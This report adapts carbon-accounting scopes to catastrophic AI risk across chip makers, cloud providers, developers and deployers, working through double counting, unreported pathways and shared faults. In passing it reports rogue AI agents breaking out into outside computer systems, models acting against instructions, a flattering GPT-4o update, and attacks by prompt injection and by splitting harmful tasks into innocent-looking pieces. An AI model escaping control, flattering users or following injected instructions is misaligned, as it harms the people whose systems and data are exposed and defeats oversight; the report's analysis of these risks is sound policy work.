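# Double counting of catastrophic AI risk across chip makers, cloud providers, developers and deployers

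## The AI supply chain and the risk its members share

Most AI products reach their users through several companies. One designs the chips, another rents out the computers that contain them, another trains the model and another sells the product. If an AI system helped cause a catastrophe, all of these companies would have contributed to it, and a regulator, court or insurer could reasonably ask any of them to answer for the risk. A risk account is a party's statement of the catastrophic risk it answers for. Double counting occurs when the same route to catastrophe appears in the risk accounts of two or more parties, and a gap is a route that appears in none. Both problems also occur in carbon accounting. For example, the same tonne of carbon dioxide can be counted by the company that burned the fuel and by every company further along the supply chain that bought the resulting product.

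Both faults start to matter once somebody sets a limit on the total risk. Suppose a government will accept only a certain amount of risk from AI each year. To estimate the total, it may have little to go on besides the companies' own accounts. Double counting makes that total too high and a gap makes it too low, though the two errors might happen to cancel out.

### The four parties

The chip maker designs the processors used to train and run AI models and sells them, mostly in bulk, to companies with data centres. The cloud provider buys those chips, installs them with the power, cooling and networking they need, and rents out computing time. The developer uses that time to train a model. The result is a very large file of numbers, the model's weights, which the developer can publish for anyone to download or keep private while selling access. The deployer builds a product on the model,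 such as a chat service or a coding assistant, and offers it to the public or to other businesses.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the members of AI supply chains into six roles, with separate roles for data suppliers, intermediaries that offer services such as fine-tuning, and users. It groups chip makers and cloud providers together as "infrastructure". This report separates them because a chip maker's involvement can end with the sale, while a cloud provider's lasts as long as the customer rents. For simplicity, this report also leaves out data suppliers and intermediaries, although a full account of a real chain would have to include them.

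A party in this sense is a role, and one company may fill several. Google fills all four. It designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud, develops the Gemini models and puts them into its own products. Microsoft, an example from Hopkins and colleagues, runs the Azure cloud and also sells Copilot, an AI assistant inside its office software. Combining roles settles some questions of responsibility, since a company cannot pass a risk to itself, but others remain. A company with a cloud can also rent computing time to other developers, and to those customers it is only a cloud provider.

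Hopkins and colleagues list dispersed responsibility among the harms that supply chains add to AI. They connect it with the older "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that the blame shifts from one to the next or disappears. Harm from AI is harder to trace than harm from, say, a faulty car part. One model's output often becomes input or training data for another, and different models can produce the same output, so an investigator may have no sure way to trace a harmful result to its source.

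### Catastrophic risk and the risk budget

California and New York law define a catastrophic risk from AI, roughly, as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars in damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) also uses this test as a benchmark. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center use the same two figures to define a major AI-enabled terrorist incident, as one of them, the computer scientist Stephen Casper, explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). Companies have set other thresholds. For example, OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Below, "catastrophe" has the statutory meaning.

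Deciding how much of this risk is too much requires a threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds, and defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A risk threshold limits that combination directly. For example, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. A compute threshold limits the amount of computation used in training, as when the EU's AI Act classes models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. A capability threshold requires additional safety measures once a model can do a specified thing.

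Computation and capability are both proxies for risk, and neither reflects who has access to a model. A model that could help make a weapon adds little risk if nobody who wants the weapon can use the model. Other industries limit risk directly. Koessler and colleagues cite the American rule for aircraft, under which a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulation treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

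Koessler and colleagues advised AI companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds until estimates of AI risk improve. A risk threshold fixed in advance leaves a company less room to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, and it allows the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons to be compared in the same units. But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a company that must stay below a set number has a reason to produce a low estimate.

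In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) start from a risk tolerance, "the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems". They think regulators should set it by democratically legitimate means, preferably as probability times severity per unit of time. A developer can then treat the tolerance as a budget and allow more risk from some capabilities than from others. For example, a developer that wants a model to be good at coding would allow more risk from the cyberattacks that this skill makes easier. Fixing any two of tolerance, capability and safeguards determines the third. If a model reaches a certain level of skill and the developer cannot provide the safeguards needed to keep the risk within the tolerance, development has to wait.

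From here on, "risk budget" means the largest total probability of catastrophe per year that a society or regulator will accept. The budget does not account for severity separately because the definition of a catastrophe already sets a minimum severity.

Campos and colleagues define the risk tolerance for society as a whole, but in their illustration developers divide this budget among capabilities, not among companies. If two developers each take on risk up to the limit, society ends up with about twice the risk it agreed to. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that the overall level of catastrophic risk "depends on the actions of multiple AI developers, not just one", and a similar one from Google DeepMind. Both statements are about rival developers, whose risks are mostly separate and add up. A developer and its cloud provider or deployers instead share a single risk, which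 each company might include in its own accounts.

In the most detailed count, no company had stated a risk budget. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. None of the twelve expressed its risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability, or described a process for setting one. OpenAI and Nvidia came closest. OpenAI put figures on severe harm but gave no probability that it would accept. Nvidia scored risks by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, but apparently did not connect the scores to particular scenarios. The twelve included Nvidia, a chip maker, and Amazon and Microsoft, which own large clouds, so the gap is not limited to specialist developers. The paper covered only published frameworks, and a company could have a figure it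 has not published.

They also scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. Newer evidence supports the same conclusion, though the count is not directly comparable. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Five had published frameworks. Their thresholds were mostly qualitative, and the numbers they did include tended to measure something other than the probability of catastrophe. Meta, for example, uses scores on cybersecurity tests to sort its models. xAI's framework counts an event as catastrophic if it poses a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage from certain weapons and attacks, a definition that gives numbers for the severity but not for the probability.

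Many companies instead use marginal risk, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines as the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline. The paper adds that developers choose different baselines. Stelling and colleagues note that under the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic might have lowered its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protections, on the grounds that Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. This reasoning may be sound for one company. But if two companies each use the other as the baseline, both can report a small addition while the risk to society is large, and neither report can be used to check the total against a budget.

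### An example chain

An example with small numbers makes these questions easier to follow, but the numbers have to be invented. Anterola and colleagues, who built one of the more explicit models of AI-enabled cyberattacks, describe their parameter values as illustrative priors. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a quantitative limit.

Their model does show where such numbers would come from. They divide the risk into pathways and, for each one, multiply the number of attempts in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm done by a success:

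expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They then add up the pathways, counting only the harm above what would have happened without AI. A pathway is one possible route to catastrophe, such as the misuse of a model through one deployer's product. Its yearly probability is roughly the first two factors multiplied together, as long as the result is small. Forty attempts a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, give a yearly probability of about 4 in 10,000.

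The example has one chip maker, C, which sells to one cloud provider, K. Two developers, D and E, rent computing time from K. D keeps its model's weights to itself and sells access to two deployers, P1 and P2, whose products send their requests to D's model on K's machines. D also uses the model internally, for its own research and programming. E uses its model only for its own purposes. That leaves four pathways, with probabilities in units of 1 in 10,000 per year:

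| Pathway | Parties involved | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| Through P1's product | C, K, D, P1 | 4 |
| Through P2's product | C, K, D, P2 | 2 |
| D's own internal use | C, K, D | 3 |
| E's own use | C, K, E | 1 |
| Total | | 10 |

Two rows have no deployer because a developer's own systems can do damage with no customer involved, for instance if AI agents working inside the company break out of their test environment and into other people's computers. In 2026, according to Harvard Gazette, rogue AI agents belonging to four large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into hundreds of company and government computer systems in the United States and Australia.

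Adding the four probabilities slightly overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe, because two could happen in the same year. If the pathways are independent, the exact chance is 9.9965 in 10,000, and the difference is too small to matter here.

The risk budget is also 10, or one chance in a thousand per year. This figure keeps the sums easy and is not a proposal. It is ten times the yearly risk from a single nuclear plant that British regulators would call unacceptable for one member of the public, and a catastrophe would kill or injure more than fifty people or do a billion dollars of damage. The budget is exactly full, so any new pathway, or any increase in an existing one, puts the total over budget unless another pathway shrinks.

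All of this assumes an observer who can see the whole table. In reality, each company would draw up its own account, and the table does not settle whose account a pathway belongs in. For example, the 4 that runs through P1's product involves P1, which has the customers; D, which made the model; K, whose machines run it; and C, which sold K the chips. There is some case for holding each of them responsible, and each can also point to one of the others.

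Three rules could decide how much of a shared risk each party answers for. Under a full charge, every party answers for all of it. Under a split share, each party answers for a portion, and the portions add up to the whole. Under a single-party charge, one party answers for all of it, usually the one best able to prevent the harm.

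## Scopes 1, 2 and 3, and how they would apply to AI risk

Companies that share responsibility for greenhouse gas emissions already report them under common rules. The most widely used are those of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a partnership convened by the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. Its first corporate standard, published in 2001, introduced the three scopes of emissions. According to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026), more than 10,000 companies now have climate targets that oblige them to compile an emissions inventory under its standards, and California is developing a programme that will require companies to disclose all three scopes.

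### The three scopes

A company's scope 1 emissions come from sources that it owns or controls, such as its boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers the emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that it buys and consumes. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, from its suppliers to the people who use its products. *What's Scope 3 Good For?* (Condon 2023) illustrates the scopes with the retailer Target. The gas that heats Target's buildings is in scope 1, and the electricity for its store lights is in scope 2. Its scope 3 includes the factory that makes the shoes it sells and the fuel that customers burn driving to buy them.

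GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* lists fifteen categories within scope 3. Eight are upstream, covering what a company buys, and seven are downstream, covering what it sells, gives away or invests in.

A worked example in GHG Protocol's *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard*, published in 2011, shows how the scopes fit together. A coal mine emits 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and sells its coal to a power generator, which emits 100 tonnes in producing 100 megawatt-hours of electricity. A utility buys all of the electricity, loses 10 megawatt-hours in its wires and delivers the other 90 to a consumer. The table gives each company's report in tonnes, with totals added:

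| Company | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mine | 5 | 0 | 100 | 105 |
| Power generator | 100 | 0 | 5 | 105 |
| Utility | 0 | 10 | 95 | 105 |
| Consumer | 0 | 90 | 15 | 105 |
| All four | 105 | 100 | 215 | 420 |

The scope 1 column adds up to 105 tonnes, the amount emitted, and the scope 2 column adds up to the generator's 100. Neither column counts anything twice, because each source has one controller and each unit of electricity has one final user. But the generator's 100 tonnes appear in its own scope 1 and again in the scope 2 of the utility and the consumer, so a total for the chain has to use scope 1 alone.

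This only works if companies use the same method to decide what they control. The 2011 standard lets a company report its equity share of each operation's emissions, all emissions from operations under its financial control, or all emissions from operations under its operational control. Suppose one company runs a power plant and owns 60% of it, and a second owns the other 40%. If the first reports by operational control and the second by equity share, together they report 140% of the plant's emissions. If they swap methods, they report 60%. GHG Protocol now proposes to drop the equity method, which would remove this mismatch.

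### Why scope 3 overlaps

In the electricity chain, all four companies report the whole 105 tonnes. The GHG Protocol accepts this on purpose and explains why with a second example. When a power generator burns fuel, the emissions count as its scope 1 emissions. The same emissions are scope 2 for whoever uses the electricity to run an appliance, and scope 3 for the appliance's manufacturer and the shop that sold it.

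Each of the four can reduce these emissions in a way the others mostly cannot. The generator can switch to a cleaner fuel, the manufacturer can design a more efficient appliance, the shop can stock more efficient models and the user can run the appliance less. If only the generator had to report, the other three would have no reported emissions to reduce. The GHG Protocol argues that scope 3 accounting lets several companies act on the same emissions at once.

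Because companies' scope 3 emissions overlap, GHG Protocol says that nobody should add them together "to determine total emissions in a given region". It considers the overlap acceptable when companies report to stakeholders or track progress towards their own targets. Double counting becomes a problem when reductions earn money or official credit, and in those cases GHG Protocol tells companies to settle by contract who owns each reduction.

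Condon argues that scope 3 figures are useful partly because the boundaries between firms are arbitrary. A company that outsources its dirtiest process moves those emissions from scope 1 to scope 3, but it is still exposed if a carbon tax raises the supplier's prices or the public finds out who the customer was. Investors who look only at scopes 1 and 2 miss this exposure. Investors also use scope 3 figures to follow a company's progress over time and to set executives' pay.

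Condon is much less keen on using scope 3 to rank companies. In a shorter article under the same title, she points out that the Protocol gives companies a lot of discretion over boundaries and methods and was not meant for comparing them, though comparison seems to be one of the main uses of the data. She reports that many people regard the double counting as "a feature, not a bug", since it reveals exposures throughout the economy. It can also show where pressure would work best, because oil wells have far fewer insurers than oil has customers. But the figures are little help in working out how much each company contributes. She cites an engineering article on the question of how much an injection pump contributes to the emissions of the car it is fitted in. An investor could sell shares in the pump's manufacturer because of its scope 3 figure, but Condon thinks it would be better to consider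 the future of the diesel engine.

### The draft revision

The 2011 standard lets a company leave out any scope 3 activity as long as it discloses and justifies the omission. GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026), a progress update from March, describes tighter rules that a working group has been drafting. Under the draft, a company would have to report at least 95% of its required scope 3 emissions. It would also have to estimate all of them, though it could use rough methods, to show that what it left out is under 5%. The group considered the objection that a company might as well report any emissions it has already estimated, but kept the threshold, with 87% of members in favour.

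The draft also adds a sixteenth category for emissions from activities that a company helps bring about without buying, selling or owning them. The working group's example is a broker who arranges the sale of a fossil fuel shipment. The broker's fee depends entirely on the sale, but the present rules give the broker no place to report the emissions. An activity counts as facilitated if the company's services, products or infrastructure enable or influence it, the company never owns or operates it, and the company earns recorded income from it. Nearly all of the category is optional, including a subcategory for licensing that explicitly covers software. A licensor that chose to report would include the emissions from its licensees' activities. The group agreed unanimously that such guidance should exist, but not on what it should require.

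These proposals have not taken effect, and the 2011 standard applies until the new one is published. In July 2026 GHG Protocol (2026) announced that it would merge its corporate standards with the corporate standard of the International Organization for Standardization. It plans to consult the public on the combined draft in the second quarter of 2027 and publish the final version in the last quarter of 2028.

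### An AI version of the scopes

The following adaptation to AI risk is this report's own, not a published standard. It uses the example chain from the previous section, with chip maker C, cloud provider K, developers D and E, and deployers P1 and P2. The chain's four pathways had values of 4 through P1's product, 2 through P2's, 3 from D's internal use and 1 from E's own use.

The counterpart of scope 1 is direct risk, which is the risk from systems whose use the party itself decides. The definition relies on decisions because a catastrophe has no physical point of emission, such as a chimney. P1 decides who can use its product and for what, so the 4 is P1's direct risk, and the 2 is P2's for the same reason. D decides how its own staff and programs use the model, so its direct risk is 3, and E's is 1. K and C have none because neither uses a model in this example.

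Scope 2 deals with something that a supplier produces as the customer consumes it. The closest equivalents in AI are a running model and rented computing time. P1 sends requests to D and gets answers back without holding a copy of D's model, much as a household draws current from the grid. Purchased risk would be any risk from the running model or rented machines that depends on the supplier's decisions, where the customer only pays for the service. The supplier would report this risk as direct and the customer would report it as purchased, just as a generator's scope 1 emissions become a household's scope 2 emissions.

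Everything else upstream and downstream goes into a third class, the counterpart of scope 3. For D, this means the pathways through P1's and P2's products. For K, it means everything its tenants do, and for C, it means everything anyone does with its chips. As in the carbon rules, a party reports each pathway only once, in the first class that fits.

| Party | Direct risk | Purchased risk | Rest of the chain | Total account |
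|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| P2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| K | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The column for purchased risk is empty because the example assigns each pathway to the one party that decides the use. In a slightly more realistic case, 1 of the 4 in P1's pathway might come from the model acting against everyone's instructions while it handles an ordinary request. P1 can do little about that, while D trains the model and supervises it as it runs. If that 1 counts as direct risk for D, D's direct risk rises from 3 to 4 and the rest of its account falls to 5. P1 then has 3 of direct risk and 1 of purchased risk. The totals remain 9 for D and 4 for P1, because a party's total depends only on which pathways run through it, not on how it classifies their risk.

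The totals also depend on how far the value chain is followed. D uses its model for research, and some of that research presumably improves what P1 buys. The carbon rules count a supplier's emissions in making whatever it sells, so a strict reading might include part of D's internal risk in P1's total. The table leaves it out because D could cause a catastrophe internally whether or not P1 was a customer. The GHG Protocol also has to set a limit, and says companies need not follow the value chain "ad infinitum".

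Direct risk adds up to 10, the true total for the chain, while the total accounts add up to 36. As with the appliance, the overlap is worth accepting because each company can do something to reduce the risk. P1 can check its customers. D can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or cut off a careless deployer. K can refuse to rent machines or switch them off, and C can choose its buyers.

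Overlap has a second advantage, which matters more for AI than for carbon, because a risk that one firm fails to report can still appear in other firms' accounts. If P1 is a small firm that files no account, the recorded direct risk falls from 10 to 6, and nobody could tell from that column that 4 is missing. The accounts of D, K and C still include the 4. The same holds when a developer publishes its model's weights and a criminal downloads them, since the criminal decides how the model is used but files no report. Similarly, in carbon accounting, emissions from the shopper's car are in no company's scope 1, but Target's scope 3 includes them.

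The details of the carbon rules would also matter for published model weights. Under the present standard, downstream emissions include those from products that a company distributes for free, which suggests that a developer would have to count the risk from what people do with its weights. But weights usually come with a licence, and the draft revision makes it optional to report emissions from licensing. A developer could prefer to treat its release as licensing and leave that risk out, so an AI version of the standard would have to rule this out.

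The totals are no better than scope 3 for ranking companies. C's total is 10 and E's is 1, but C could be a careful seller of chips and E a reckless developer. C and K have identical accounts, although K can shut down a customer's system today and C usually cannot once it has sold the chips. C is the party most like the maker of the injection pump. C's account shows that a great deal of risk depends on its product, but not how much of that risk C could remove by acting better.

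### Who controls a hosted model

The parallel with carbon is weakest on control, because a chimney normally has one operator, while several companies control a hosted model. P1 decides who may have an account, what the product can do and which tools the model can use. D decides how the model is trained and which requests its filters block, and it can change the model overnight. K runs the machines and guards the building that houses them.

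The Protocol's three methods for drawing boundaries do not settle which company is responsible. Under the equity method, K may own the machines and D the model while neither owns any of P1. Under financial control, each company controls its own business and none controls the combination. Operational control is also divided, because K operates the hardware, D operates the model and P1 operates the product. An electricity meter marks where the generator's responsibility ends and the customer's begins, but a request to a model has no such point because D's training and P1's instructions both shape the answer.

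The effect on the accounts is similar to that of the power plant with two owners. If P1 and D both claim the pathway through P1's product as direct risk, the direct column adds up to 14. If each decides that the other is in control, it adds up to 6, and a regulator with a budget of 10 would conclude that there is room for more risk when the budget is already full. The second mistake is more likely, since companies rarely want to be held responsible for a catastrophe.

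The definition of direct risk settles this by assigning each pathway to the party that decides the use, even though others influence it. The rule gives one answer for every pathway in the example, but some cases are harder. P1 might let its business customers configure the product and resell it. Or D might run an AI agent for P1 on D's own systems, where D chooses the tools and P1 only sets the goal. A workable standard would need a list of such cases with a ruling on each, as the carbon standard has for leased equipment and franchises.

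Another option is to ask each party about its own decisions instead of assigning the pathway to one party. K would report how it protects weights from theft, D how its model responds to dangerous requests, and P1 how it screens customers. This is closer to how safety engineers think and probably more useful for finding weak points. But it would produce no probabilities to compare with a budget, and no single party's report would cover a catastrophe that requires two of these defences to fail together.

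### Other companies' models in the cloud

K's account depends mostly on how it treats its customers' models. The carbon rules are fairly clear about the equivalent case. When a company leases out equipment it owns, the emissions from running that equipment belong in the owner's scope 3, under downstream leased assets, unless they are already in its scope 1 or 2. A cloud provider rents out computers, so by analogy its account should include the risk from the models that its customers train and run on them.

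A safety framework that covers only the models a company builds itself is, in these terms, a scope 1 report. Suppose K also had a small model of its own, with a risk of 1. K's total account would then be 11, and a framework limited to its own model would cover about 9% of it. The draft carbon rules would require 95%. The risk that Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia could report for their own models might be a small part of the risk that passes through their products.

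The way a cloud provider does business could change what it has to report without changing the risk. If K rents machines to D, the arrangement resembles leased equipment, which the Protocol's minimum boundary includes. If K instead lists D's model in an online marketplace and takes a commission on each sale, the arrangement resembles facilitated activities. The draft lists marketplaces that act as agents among these activities, and reporting them is optional. P1 could reach the same model on the same machines by either route. An AI standard should treat the two alike, or providers will have a reason to prefer commissions.

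K would probably object that it does not know what its tenants are doing, and that it promised them not to look. The objection has some merit. K's 10 includes 3 from D's internal use of a model whose weights D keeps private, and K may be unable to estimate that 3 without D's help. Corporations make much the same complaint about scope 3, that they cannot control or measure what their suppliers do, and Condon thinks regulators should be sceptical of it when it comes from large companies. Big buyers increasingly use contracts to get environmental commitments from their suppliers. K could likewise require a risk estimate from anyone renting a large number of chips, and copy D's figure into its own account. That would be easy, though K's account would then be only as reliable as D's.

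### Estimates, years and contracts

The carbon chain also works because the companies agree on the numbers. In the Protocol's electricity example, each megawatt-hour carries one tonne of carbon dioxide, and the utility and the consumer both use that figure. Nobody can measure a probability of catastrophe that way. D might put the pathway through P1's product at 4 and K might put it at 1, and both could defend their method. The draft revision would partly remedy a milder form of this problem by requiring companies to sort their scope 3 figures by the type of data behind them, so that a reader can tell a supplier's own data from an estimate based on spending. A similar rule for AI might separate figures based on tests of the actual model from figures based on expert judgement. However, the carbon draft would let companies that cannot or will not sort their data mark it as unclassified, and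 nearly all AI risk figures could end up with that label.

Weak estimates are also the main reason not to copy the 95% rule. For carbon, the largest sources are usually easy to recognise, and what a company leaves out of its scope 3 is often in another company's scope 1. To leave out 5% of a catastrophic risk, a company must know which pathways are unlikely, and its estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. C, K and D could all drop the same pathway for the same mistaken reason. A better rule might require each party to list every pathway it knows of, with or without a rough figure, and let it omit only those that another named party has agreed to report.

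Risk also needs to be assigned to years differently from emissions. A manufacturer reports the emissions from a product's whole expected lifetime in the year of the sale. Suppose C sold all of K's chips in one year, and the chips last five years and together carry a risk of 10 per year. Under the carbon rule, C would report 50 in the first year and nothing for the next four, which makes no sense against a budget of 10 per year. The table above instead counts the chips in use. This fits the budget, but C must then know what happened to chips it sold years ago, which is much harder than counting sales.

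The dispute over how to calculate scope 2 emissions is another warning. GHG Protocol allows two methods, one based on the grid a company draws power from and the other on its contracts. Under the second, a company can lower its reported emissions by paying for wind power that has no connection to its own supply. Critics have attacked this method for years, and GHG Protocol's recent consultation on scope 2 left the disagreement unresolved. GHG Protocol may end up offering several methods.

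P1 might try something similar by paying D to accept legal liability for any misuse of the product. The contract would decide who pays after a catastrophe, but unless it also led D to add safeguards, the chance of a catastrophe would still be 4, and P1 should still report 4. While the revision continues, GHG Protocol advises companies that want to report both physical and contractual emissions to keep them in separate statements, "without netting between categories".

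## Why the parties' reported risks cannot be added up

Emissions from different sources add up exactly, so the coal mine's 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the power generator's 100 tonnes make 105 tonnes. Probabilities add up only approximately, and only when they belong to different pathways. If two pathways each had a 60% chance of ending in catastrophe this year, the total chance could not be 120%.

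For two events A and B, the rule is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term is the chance that both happen in the same year. For small, independent risks it is tiny. In the example chain, the chance of one catastrophe through P1's product and another from D's internal use is 12 in 100 million. The error from leaving the term out grows with the probabilities. If ten independent pathways each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, those chances add up to 100%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 65%.

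The last term is also larger when pathways share a cause. P1 and P2 both use D's model. Suppose that only a flaw in the model could cause a catastrophe through P2's product, and that the same flaw would always cause one through P1's product too. The chance of both is then 2, so the chance of a catastrophe through at least one of the two pathways is 4 instead of 6, and the total for the chain is 8 instead of 10.

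Whatever the causes, a regulator who adds up correct estimates for a complete list of pathways may overestimate the chance of at least one catastrophe but cannot underestimate it.

### Adding the six accounts

The formula also works for whole accounts. D's account totals 9 and K's totals 10, for a sum of 19. Every pathway in D's account is also in K's, so the overlap is 9 and the two accounts together cover a risk of 10.

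The six accounts add up to 36. The pathway through P1's product contributes 16 of this because four accounts include it. The pathway through P2's product is also in four accounts and contributes 8. D's internal use is in three accounts and contributes 9, and E's own use contributes 3.

A regulator who knew only the reported sum of 36 could not correct it by dividing by a standard number. Dividing by 4, for the four layers of the supply chain, gives 9, which is too low because two of the pathways have no deployer. Dividing by 3.6 gives the correct total of 10, but only someone who already knew that total could work out the 3.6.

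The sum can also change when the risk does not. If D bought P1, the merged company would file one account of 9 instead of separate accounts of 9 and 4, and the sum would fall to 32. If a reseller came between P1 and its customers, the sum would rise to 40. Trends in the sum are also unreliable. If the pathway through P1's product grows from 4 to 5 while D cuts its internal risk from 3 to 1.8, the true total falls to 9.8, but the sum rises to 36.4.

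### Limits on each company

Overlap causes a bigger problem when a regulator uses the accounts to set limits. Suppose the regulator divides the budget of 10 equally among the six parties, which gives each a limit of 1.67, and counts each party's full account against that limit. K's account contains every pathway in the chain, so K would have to reduce the whole chain's risk to 1.67, a sixth of what the government was willing to accept.

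Koessler and colleagues point out that choosing an acceptable level of risk means weighing the harm against the benefits and the cost of precautions. If the limit is six times too strict, K might have to turn away customers whose products the government had decided were worth the risk.

The opposite mistake is to let each party use the whole budget but count only its direct risk. P1, P2, D and E could then each go up to 10, for a total of 40, without breaking a rule. The limits would have no effect on K and C, which have no direct risk. The excess also grows with the number of companies. A hundred deployers at the limit would together create about a 9.5% chance of catastrophe every year, if their risks were independent.

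The table shows the most risk that the example chain could carry under each combination:

| Limit for each party | What counts against it | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | Full account | 1.67 |
| 1.67 | Direct risk only | 6.67 |
| 10 | Full account | 10 |
| 10 | Direct risk only | 40 |

If the limits add up to the budget, the risks counted against them must add up to the true risk. Equal limits on direct risk meet this condition and keep the chain within the budget, but they leave a third of it unused because K and C cannot use their shares. P1 would also exceed its limit with its direct risk of 4, even though the chain is exactly on budget.

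The combination that gives 10 seems to work only because K and C are on every pathway. If a second chip maker and a second cloud provider supplied a separate chain, each chain could reach 10 and the total could reach 20.

### Pathways in no account

The sum of the companies' reported risks is a safe overestimate only if every pathway to catastrophe appears in at least one report. The companies may all miss some pathways, because each mostly examines its own product.

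This can happen, for example, when an attacker uses several models. Erik Jones and colleagues found in 2024 that attackers can do harm by combining models that are each safe on their own. Attackers can also split a harmful task into parts that look innocent. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, found that leading AI agents usually refused harmful tasks when given them whole, but refused significantly less often when given the same tasks in pieces.

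Suppose an attacker gets half the steps of an attack from P1's product and the other half from a model that another developer, F, runs on a different cloud. Neither half is dangerous alone. P1, D and K test whether P1's product will help with the whole attack, find that it will not, and record no risk. F does the same with its own model. If the true risk of this pathway were 1, the true total would be 11, but the total in the accounts would still be 10. The formula for overlaps cannot correct this, because it only adjusts for pathways that somebody has listed.

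In *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, Sheh and Geappen (2025) argue that the risks from an AI system's suppliers may interact rather than simply accumulate, with effects on the final system that are hard to deduce. They also note that the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, deals mainly with one organisation using one system and covers supply chains only briefly.

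A known example is what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", a term also used in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). An AI system is open to attack if it has access to private data, reads content from untrusted sources and can send messages to the outside world. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and the system may follow them and send out the data. The data access, web search and email tool might come from three suppliers, and each could correctly report that its own component leaks nothing. If the data included the passwords to a power station, the result could be much worse than a leak.

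Harm could also come from AI agents that belong to different companies and deal with each other. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the feedback loops between trading algorithms that have caused sudden market crashes. It also gives a small example from early 2023, when users persuaded Microsoft's Bing chatbot to play an evil character and posted the results online. Bing then used these posts as context in later conversations, which apparently made the character easier to bring out again. None of these episodes has lasted long or caused a catastrophic loss, but the paper estimates that no more than fifty people in the world study such failures full-time.

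Finding these pathways would require testing products from several companies together, because comparing the accounts more carefully would not reveal them. Until that testing is done, a regulator could hold back part of the budget, for example by allowing the listed pathways only 8 of the 10. The size of this reserve would be mostly guesswork, but allowing the full 10 assumes that the missing pathways carry no risk.

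### One fault, many losses

Shared causes matter even when the accounts contain no overlaps or gaps. Suppose 1,000 companies each deploy a product, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of losing $10 million because of it. The expected number of losses is 1,000 × 0.001, or one a year. This is true whether or not the causes are independent, because averages add up exactly. But the years look very different if all 1,000 products use the same model and every loss comes from the same fault in it:

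| | Independent causes | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one loss | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of more than five losses | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| Chance of 1,000 losses | Practically zero | 0.1% |

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss in any given year. If the causes are independent, most years bring zero, one or two losses, whereas a single shared fault would hit all 1,000 companies at once about once in 1,000 years and cause no losses in other years. The shared fault therefore looks much safer if judged only by the chance of any loss. In practice the causes would be mixed. If a tenth of each company's risk came from the shared fault, all 1,000 companies would suffer losses together about once in 10,000 years.

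A catastrophe can go unreported when its losses are spread across many deployers. If 1,000 deployers of the same model each face a loss of $10 million, the total is $10 billion, but none of them would list its own loss because it is far below the billion-dollar threshold for a catastrophe. Only the model's developer, or perhaps its cloud provider, could be expected to notice that the small risks have the same source.

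A mild example of a fault spreading this way occurred in 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable. It reversed the change a week later, after many users complained that the model flattered them. Trout and colleagues cite this as a deliberate change by one developer that turned out to be undesirable for many people at once.

### What insurers have said

Insurers worry about this problem, which they call accumulation. An insurer can cover many independent losses because the number per year is fairly predictable, and premiums from customers who have no losses help pay the claims of those who do. If every customer makes a claim in the same week, the premiums will not be enough.

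Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in a November 2025 Financial Times story that the insurance industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misbehaving agent, but not a failure at an AI provider that caused a thousand losses at once. A thousand losses of $400 million would come to $400 billion. For comparison, Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* cites an estimate by the reinsurer Munich Re that the global cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion last year.

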